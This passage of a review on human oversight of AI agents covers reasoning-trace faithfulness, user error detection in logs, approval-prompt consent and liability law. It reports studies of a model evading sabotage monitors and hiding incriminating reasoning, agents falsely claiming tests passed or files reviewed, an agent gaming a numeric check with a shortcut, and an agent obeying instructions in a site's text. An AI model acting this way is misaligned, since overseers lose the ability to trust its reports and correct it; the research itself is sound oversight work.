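Keyword matching can overcount acknowledgments. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), another hint experiment, counted a response as acknowledging the hint if it contained any term from a list that included "notice" and "note that". A model could easily use those words without referring to the hint.

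*Lie to Me* also found that models were less likely to acknowledge hints that involved social pressure than those that involved breaking a rule. The models' reasoning also often showed awareness of a hint that their final answer didn't mention, so people who read only the answer would miss some influences that the full trace reveals. A summary of the trace might or might not include them.

Newer models' reasoning isn't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and Astra was less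 likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But OpenAI's monitors read the full chain of thought, so a user who sees only a summary is unlikely to do better.

Faithfulness matters more for some errors than for others. A traveller who reads the wrong hotel date in a trace can correct it, whatever caused the mistake. But suppose the agent picked a hotel because it followed an instruction in the booking site's text, and its trace gives the central location as the reason. The traveller checks the map, finds that the hotel is central, and approves the booking. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the general danger that reasoning text can present a valid route to an answer while omitting factors that were critical to it.

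*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that traces are more faithful when a model needs to write out its reasoning to get the answer right. A trace may therefore be a better guide to how a model did a long calculation than to how it chose between two hotels, which it could do without writing anything down.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

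Even a faithful trace is hard to use if readers can't tell which parts of it affected the result. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 university graduates 50 questions about traces for simple maths problems. Each question highlighted a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose which of the four, if deleted, would make the model write a different target sentence.

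Participants were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer over a question or had more experience with AI did no better. On questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

This result is less damaging to oversight than it sounds. In one question, the model calculates how far a runner goes in a week and writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably trace this to the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The distance was also in the original problem, so the model could still find it when the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, whereas deleting the filler changed what the model wrote next. A user doesn't need to know this to check the answer.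 The models also solved every problem correctly, so participants had no wrong answers to catch. Levy and colleagues give good reason to doubt people's explanations of how a model uses its own text, but people might still be able to spot mistakes in that text.

Du and colleagues measured something closer to what a user wants to know, which is how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer:

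importance = P(same answer, given the trace up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given the trace before the step)

The researchers estimated these probabilities by restarting the model 50 times from each point in the trace and counting how often it reached the same answer. One trace for a geometry problem contained two similar sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made an error. The first had no effect. The second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%, so its importance was 0.42. A reader would struggle to tell from the sentences alone which one mattered.

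Du and colleagues tested AI judges, not people. Judges trained for the task identified the important steps fairly well in traces that led to wrong answers, but poorly in traces that led to right ones. This is mildly encouraging for finding errors, though ordinary users have no such training. Some errors also have no obvious turning point. The one model they tested in its reasoning mode, a small one, moved towards its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

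### Easier traces, but not better checking

To make traces easier to use, Schröppel (2026) divided solutions into self-contained steps with labelled goals and premises (*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). Users could click on a step to see which earlier steps it relied on, or correct the step and have the model redo the rest. In a test published in August, 80 people used either this version or an ordinary trace to check two correct and two incorrect answers to simple maths problems.

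People rated the structured trace more useful and easier to use, but those who used it judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who used an ordinary trace. Of the 37 people who used the structured trace, 13 recognised at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 who used the ordinary one. Among the people who recognised a wrong answer, feedback on the wrong answers led to a correct solution 36% of the time with the structured trace and 60% with the ordinary one.

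The differences in judgement and correction were not statistically significant, so the new format may not have done any harm. But there is no sign that it helped people catch errors. The structured solutions were also about three times as long. Research on medical consent found a similar gap between satisfaction and understanding.

Another approach is to mark the suspicious steps. In March, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues published ReasonDiag, a tool that checks a reasoning trace for factual and logical errors, highlights them in red and draws lines to show how each one affects later steps. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text.

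On 13 traces that people had annotated sentence by sentence, the tool caught 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Users would have to dismiss about two false alarms for every real error it flagged. The researchers chose this balance because a missed error leaves the user searching the whole trace. But users may learn to ignore the red marks, as many Chrome users did with certificate warnings.

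### Who benefits from a trace?

Traces look most useful to people who already suspect an error and want to find its cause. A maths student who tried ReasonDiag had to explain why an answer was wrong. She followed the red marks back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it. Another participant, checking a question about baseball, noticed that the model had first described a statistic as uncertain and later treated it as a fact. The answer alone wouldn't have revealed either mistake.

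Someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer probably gains less. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 63.6% when they also saw the trace. For people who had no idea how to solve it, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. The groups were small, so these differences may be due to chance. They are plausible, though, because people who can't check an answer directly have little besides the trace to go on, and people who can check it don't need the trace.

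For our traveller, the reasoning is worth reading if the agent may have misread the request or confused the dates, and there is still time to intervene. It is much less useful for spotting something the agent has overlooked. If the trace doesn't mention refunds, the fare may be refundable or the agent may never have checked, and the traveller will have to ask the agent or read the airline's fare conditions.

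## Can users find mistakes in a record of what the agent did?

Once the agent has finished, the traveller also has an action log to read. A finished log should be easier to check than a plan or a running commentary, because the agent has made all its choices and the log no longer changes while the user reads. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and her colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on whether people find mistakes this way. It describes three studies of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks users to approve its plans. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

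### A pizza, some recipes and an aquarium

In the first study, each person supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to an alphabetical file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The screen showed a written description of every action, along with summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. People could also edit the plan or take over, so the results measure how well the person and the agent did together.

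The result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe files and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The marking was generous. For example, one person noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes but decided that five was probably enough, and this wasn't counted as a failure.

The aquarium task shows how a small mistake can survive a review. The sum is simple:

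saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (cost of the annual passes)

For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated one. If its estimate were $5 too high, the saving for one child's four visits would be $20 too high, and nothing about the total would look odd. Only three of the six noticed that the price was an estimate, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

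The calculation also depended on choices that nobody had discussed. The three people who noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. Only two people noticed the agent's assumption about Washington residency, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for the residents' price, but the agent failed to provide it.

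Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if something seemed wrong. That is a reasonable way to save time, but while they would notice an implausible saving of $4,000, they would miss one that was wrong by $20. Others noticed a problem but did not act on it. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway.

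### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the full log wordy and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand and tested them in a second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a short paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third display listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, followed by the agent's assumptions, for example that the family wouldn't bring guests. The full log remained available with all three.

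Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged answers that the agent had already produced. With each display, they saw three answers, two of which were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7 min 7 s | 92% |
| Citations | 52% | 4 min 54 s | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9 min 2 s | 100% |

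When people accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A reasonable process is much weaker evidence of a right answer than an unreasonable process is of a wrong one, because an agent can choose sensible steps and carry one out badly. A flowchart box labelled "Find youth ticket price" looks the same whether the agent found the price, misread it or made it up. The amount of supporting evidence also reassured some people, although they didn't always open all of it.

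A list of assumptions solves part of this problem because it gives the user something to object to, such as "Estimated the youth price". One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent couldn't find.

However, the percentages imply that people judged only 23 wrong answers with each display, catching 15 with the best display and 9 with the worst. Each display also had its own set of questions, and the list may have had easier ones. The list may also have helped partly because it left people unsatisfied. People using it returned to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. One participant found the list so confusing that they "mainly had to go check the whole trajectory" themselves.

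### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking the symbol took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

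The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in relation to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old one, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. So

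g ≈ 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 ≈ −0.65,

a medium-sized gain in speed.

| | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the new display, people made two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper's figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole improvement came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one.

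The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.0), so doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, their confidence was about the same for wrong answers (4.8) and right ones (4.7), so doubt no longer helped them spot mistakes. The researchers suspect that the green ticks caused this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got one.

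The samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The interval for speed runs from a very large gain to a slight loss, and the interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. The study can't establish that the display makes no difference to accuracy, but it does make a dramatic improvement unlikely. The confidence result only just excludes zero, and it rests on 11 missed errors per display, some probably missed by the same people.

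Participants could also use the web freely, and many simply did the task again themselves. Few people would do that at home.

### Checks that can't find the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with programmers, also found confident mistakes. Thirty-six people each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

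In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but many of their checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

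The 39% figure isn't a general detection rate, because these participants were checking code more than logs and the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. But the result is still a reason for caution, because several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and tests can catch only the defects they cover.

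A correct result can also hide a bad method. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology team test agents on ordinary laboratory work. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, described one agent's answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. Instead, it used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed.

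The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the record of what the agent had done. The record was valuable because the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with another group of flies. But the reviewers were specialists who knew what the method should have been, and checking it was their job.

Even specialists can struggle to find a mistake that leaves everything looking normal. In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's legs were on the ground and when they were swinging. Ryo's quick check was to plot the left and right legs, which should alternate. But one of the programming languages counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the legs still alternate, so the plot doesn't reveal the error.

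### When the record is wrong

The one failed pizza order in the first study had a different cause. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log showed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have caught the mistake by checking the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

Finding mistakes is difficult partly because a "log" can be either an automatic record of each command or click, made by the software that runs the agent, or the descriptions and final report that the agent writes itself. Most people read what the agent writes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

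A summary has to leave things out, so that ratio isn't a problem in itself. But some reports claimed work that didn't appear in the automatic record. One stated that all tests had passed, when the record showed only searches through the test files and no command that ran the tests. Another stated that a new request to merge code had been created, but the record contained no command that would have created one. The researchers couldn't say how common such claims were, because the AI model they used to check them was too lenient when they compared its verdicts with their own.

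They also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. The measure is rough because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file. If the pattern holds, though, a user who compares the report with the plan they approved will be wrongly reassured that the agent followed it.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured one kind of false report more precisely. They asked agents based on 12 recent models to review collections of files, and used the automatic record to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or failed to mention the gap. Together,

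0.679 × 0.804 ≈ 0.55,

so more than half of all runs ended with a misleading account. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates will be lower in much everyday use. Users do still encounter it. In the user complaints studied in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 of the reported failures (10.3%) involved an agent misdescribing its own actions. One user later found that the agent hadn't updated one of 15 files it had reported as done. Such complaints can cover only the false reports that someone discovered.

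An automatic record works well for catching unread files, because anyone can compare the files opened with the files in the folder. It works less well for the pizza order, because a record that the agent clicked "Add to cart" doesn't prove that the fries were in the cart.

### Uses for a log after the event

By the time a log is complete, the user can no longer consent to the agent's actions beforehand. The log can still help them fix what went wrong, though repairs are often not simple. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to return to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every fix, in case the agent had changed something else. Tools that pick out the important decisions from a long log could reduce this work.

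Users can also learn where an agent is likely to go wrong by seeing its past mistakes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better without checking more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and seeing the results may have made people suspect a trick. The added caution may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second group had just six people, so the researchers treat the drop as suggestive.

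Finally, a log can help someone else establish what happened. If the traveller disputes the hotel charge, an automatic record could show whether the wrong date came from the traveller's request or from the agent. This only works if the record is kept and the right people can see it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations insist on access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent audit before they adopt an agent, so that they don't have to rely on the seller's goodwill if something goes wrong. Organisations would also need to check that the logs record individual actions. OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT agent don't, so they can't show the step at which a booking went wrong.

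## Is a user's approval genuine consent, and who answers for the result?

A record that shows where the wrong hotel date came from may also show the traveller clicking "approve" a minute before the payment. The hotel, the bank and the agent's maker could all cite that click if the traveller asks for a refund. Whether the traveller really consented is a separate question from whether they have to pay.

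### Three users

Faden and Beauchamp's demanding sense of consent requires intention, understanding, authorisation and freedom from control. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* explains that people who authorise something take on some responsibility for what follows and hand over their authority to do it, and that they must understand they are doing both.

| Condition | Edits the plan | Clicks "allow" on the fiftieth prompt | Turns prompts off |
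|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Yes | Doubtful if the click is a reflex | Yes |
| Understanding | Of the goal and limits | Often very little | Depends on how well they know the agent |
| Freedom from control | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Authorisation | Of the plan | Of little they hadn't already allowed | Of the kinds of action they could foresee |

Someone who adds "the hotel must be refundable" to a plan has used their own judgement and knows roughly what they are authorising. Their consent can be genuine even if the plan is bad, because people are free to authorise bad plans. But they haven't consented to flaws they didn't know about. In He and colleagues' experiment, the people who accepted the faulty currency plan authorised two trades and did not agree to an agent that would stop after the first.

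The fiftieth click is much weaker as consent. By that stage Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands, so most of them can't have been judging the command in front of them. A person can press a button on purpose without meaning to give permission. Still, a developer may recognise a command at a glance and know exactly what it does. Weak consent also hardly matters for many prompts, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a requirement for substantial interventions, not trivial ones.

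The user who turns prompts off may have given the best consent of the three, despite looking the most careless. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment. A developer who knows what the agent can reach, confines it to an isolated environment and then turns off the prompts has done something similar. But a developer who turns them off out of irritation, believing that the agent will still ask before doing anything serious, doesn't understand what they have authorised.

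Broad consent can also go out of date. A user might turn off approval prompts when an agent can only edit files. If an update later lets the agent send email, the user has never considered those emails, let alone authorised them.

### Is a chance to refuse enough?

Contract law generally holds people to terms they had a fair opportunity to read, whether or not they read them. Faden and Beauchamp describe a similar rule in medicine, a North Carolina statute under which a signed consent form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient did not.

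There are good reasons for such rules. A hotel can't know what a customer is thinking, and it may have turned away other guests after accepting the booking. If people could escape any agreement by not reading it, they would have a reason not to read, and sellers would be reluctant to deal with them. On this view, a user who sees a clear prompt with a working "deny" button has been given everything they are owed.

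The opposing view is that agreement without understanding authorises very little. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that because consent permits acts that would otherwise violate someone's rights, the person giving it must understand what they are authorising, be competent and act voluntarily. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin applied a similar idea to standard-form contracts in *Boilerplate* (2013). Companies remove important rights, such as the right to sue in court, through terms that hardly anyone reads. Radin objects to calling this consent, because the law then gives something closer to a notice the moral force of a real agreement.

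A third position, between these two, fits agents rather well. The American legal theorist Karl Llewellyn suggested in 1960 that people who sign a standard form agree specifically to the few terms they discussed and give "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as those terms aren't unreasonable. Our traveller discussed the city, the dates and the budget. They can reasonably consent to delegating the trip as a whole without following each step, as they could with a human travel agent.

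If that is right, the fiftieth click adds less than it seems to, because the original delegation already covers a routine command and a reflexive click doesn't make an outrageous command acceptable. But Llewellyn's idea depends on users knowing roughly what is normal. People have far less experience with agents than with hotels, so a newcomer may not know that an agent could search their email for a passport number. The idea also depends on someone being able to strike out the unreasonable parts later. A court can do that with an unfair clause by refusing to enforce it, but this remedy can't restore a file that an agent has deleted.

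The "chance to refuse" view is strongest when the hotel relies on it, because the hotel had no part in designing the prompt. It is weaker when the agent's maker relies on it, because the maker decides how often users have to click and what they see when they do. A maker that has measured how many dangerous commands people approve has a weak case for treating each approval as a considered decision.

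### How approval moves blame

An approval can change who looks responsible for a mistake without making the mistake any less likely. If one of Anthropic's testers had been an employee approving a real command that wiped a company's files, the log would have shown the agent's request followed by the employee's "yes". A manager reading it would probably ask why the employee had agreed, and might not consider the dozens of harmless prompts that came before.

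Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was shut. Passi and Singh see the same danger for people who supervise agents, and also call them "liability sponges".

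Users can still be partly at fault, because they chose the goal and the product and had the last chance to stop the action. If they were never at fault, they would have less reason to check. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorises an act may share responsibility for it or bear all of it, but they assume that whoever carries it out acts responsibly and without negligence. An agent that books the wrong night may not meet that condition. Because software can't pay compensation, a company has to bear the agent's share of any responsibility.

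Elish's argument is best read as an objection to blaming people out of proportion to the control they had. A traveller who approves a clearly displayed $3,000 fare has plenty of control and can fairly be expected to pay, but one who approves an unintelligible request for broader access to a connected app has very little control.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews the decision.

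The argument applies only partly to agents, because governments use algorithms on people who often can't opt out, whereas nobody has to book a holiday through an agent. Poor oversight may also be better than none. Anthropic's testers did stop some dangerous commands, and a company that dropped its prompts without replacing them would lose that protection. Green proposes asking for evidence first, which seems right for agents too, and Anthropic's experiment is close to what he has in mind.

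### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, won't help our traveller. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers only high-risk systems. These include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants could qualify, but one that books flights for its user ordinarily wouldn't. The duties fall on the companies that supply such systems and the organisations that use them. The Act doesn't treat people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers" with duties.

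The article requires that people be able to effectively oversee the systems it covers. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. In Passi and Singh's terms, these requirements include knowledge and observation as well as control and intervention.

The article also requires suppliers to enable overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since the students in Vance and colleagues' study grew careless even though they knew exactly what to refuse. The article is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two competent and trained people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border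 control.

None of this applies yet. According to an online edition of *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

American law had rules for purchases by software long before today's agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that 49 states have adopted. Under section 14, software acting for two parties can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A shopping agent can therefore probably commit its user to a purchase, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains.

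Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it. A traveller who types 12 May instead of 13 May on a hotel's website, and is charged without a chance to check, could probably cancel, but not after sleeping in the room.

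But our traveller's own agent chose the wrong date, and the Act's drafters meant this rule only for human slips. They left software errors to any security procedure the parties had agreed on, the contract, and the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 more broadly, as letting people out of an agent's purchases when they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. If the law treats an agent's actions as its user's, it could treat the agent's errors as the user's too, which would support the Forum's reading. The drafters' explanation counts against this reading, though.

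On either reading, the rule depends on whether there was an opportunity to correct the mistake, not whether anyone used it. A confirmation screen that the traveller dismisses unread could therefore be enough to defeat the claim. The Future of Privacy Forum advises companies to manage the risk of cancelled purchases with review steps such as confirmation prompts, because they can't remove the rule in their terms of service. A prompt can be useful to a company for this reason even if it rarely helps users catch mistakes.

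### Who pays?

The most prominent court decision of 2026 on shopping agents concerned hacking law. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that had blocked the assistant from the site. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court described the assistant as a tool and held that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. It was important that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon.

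The ruling is narrow and doesn't make users responsible for everything their agents do. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. They left open claims based on contracts or on negligence and other civil wrongs, and said a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. They were also partly protecting users, since a broader reading of the federal law could have exposed people to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

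A software industry group supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator answers for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Everything-PR reports that the court denied the request in September.

British guidance is clearer about agents that businesses use. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer regulator, says businesses are responsible if an agent they use breaks the law. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) adds that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. So if a hotel's own agent misleads the traveller about refunds, the hotel can't blame its software supplier. The guidance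 covers how businesses treat customers, and doesn't settle what happens when the customer's agent makes the mistake.

The traveller might instead ask the bank to reverse the charge. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), PYMNTS's report on a banking conference in November, notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Under US rules for debit cards, a consumer who gives a card to another person is generally liable when that person exceeds their instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. The rule was written with relatives and co-workers in mind, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as another person under it, especially if courts regard the agent as a tool.

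A New York enforcement attorney told the conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would put the losses on the party best able to improve the agent, but it is not yet a general rule. In June, an executive quoted in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) said that the industry still had no agreement on fraud, refunds and returns. Providers may try to disclaim responsibility in their terms, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that makes the user responsible for everything.

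### What a recorded approval proves

These disputes give companies a strong reason to keep records of what users approve. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa requires companies that offer payments through agents to verify the user's instruction, limit transactions to what the user delegated, and preserve the details. Even if a company follows those rules, a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

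A good record can show that someone using the traveller's account pressed "approve", and when. If it includes what was on the screen, it can also show that the correct price and the wrong date were both visible. That is useful evidence of a chance to object, and it protects honest sellers from customers who simply regret a purchase. The record can also protect the traveller, because it is their best evidence if they approved a refundable room and the agent bought a non-refundable one.

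The record doesn't show that the traveller read the screen, understood it or noticed the date. An approval also doesn't prove that the agent then did what the prompt described. That takes a separate record of the action. A bank often has neither record. PYMNTS observes that it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the effect of an electronic signature depends on its context and surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties, so courts can look beyond the click itself. A single approval after two minutes on a payment page suggests that the traveller considered the purchase. Fifty approvals in a row, each within a second of the prompt appearing, suggest that nobody was reading the prompts, and the evidence for this would come from the company's own log.

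## Can plans, prompts and logs be redesigned so that users catch more?

If a log shows fifty approvals, each within a second of the prompt, an obvious response is to change the prompts. Researchers have tried asking for approval at better moments, letting users steer each step, picking out the decisions that matter, and making users think before they see the AI's answer. Several of these redesigns made the work quicker or left users feeling more in control, but far fewer studies measured whether users caught more errors.

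### Asking at better moments

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When something was wrong, people usually went back to the start of the record to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

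An early mistake is expensive under this routine, but so is constant checking. For a stretch of n steps between one check and the next, the expected time is roughly

time = confirm + Σ P(first error at step m) × (inspect steps 1 to m + redo steps m to n),

where Σ means adding up the cases in which the first error comes at step 1, step 2 and so on.

Take an invented example with four steps, each with a 90% chance of being right. A check takes 5 seconds, inspecting one step in the record takes 3, and redoing a step takes 20. An error in the first step therefore costs 3 seconds to find and 80 to redo. If the user checks only at the end, the expected time is

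5 + (0.1 × 83) + (0.09 × 66) + (0.081 × 49) + (0.073 × 32) ≈ 25.5 seconds.

With one check halfway and another at the end, each half takes

5 + (0.1 × 43) + (0.09 × 26) ≈ 11.6 seconds,

or 23.3 seconds in total. Checking every step takes 29.2 seconds, because the user spends so long confirming correct work. If each step were 95% reliable, a single check at the end would be slightly quicker than two. (The example ignores second mistakes after a correction. The full model includes them, and allows each step its own reliability and costs.)

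Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited pictures and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Almost all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer.

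The study measured time and preference but reports no detection rate. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The model also assumes that users recognise a wrong result whenever they check. It treats an approved step and all earlier steps as correct. If our traveller approves the wrong hotel date at a checkpoint and later notices a problem, the search for its cause will start in the wrong place, after the checkpoint.

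The model also takes only time into account. In a simulation of a 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when the agent got 99% right. A single check saves time, but an agent that gets 99% of steps right still makes at least one mistake in about 15% of 16-step tasks, and it may have paid for the hotel before the user checks its work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

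### Control over each step

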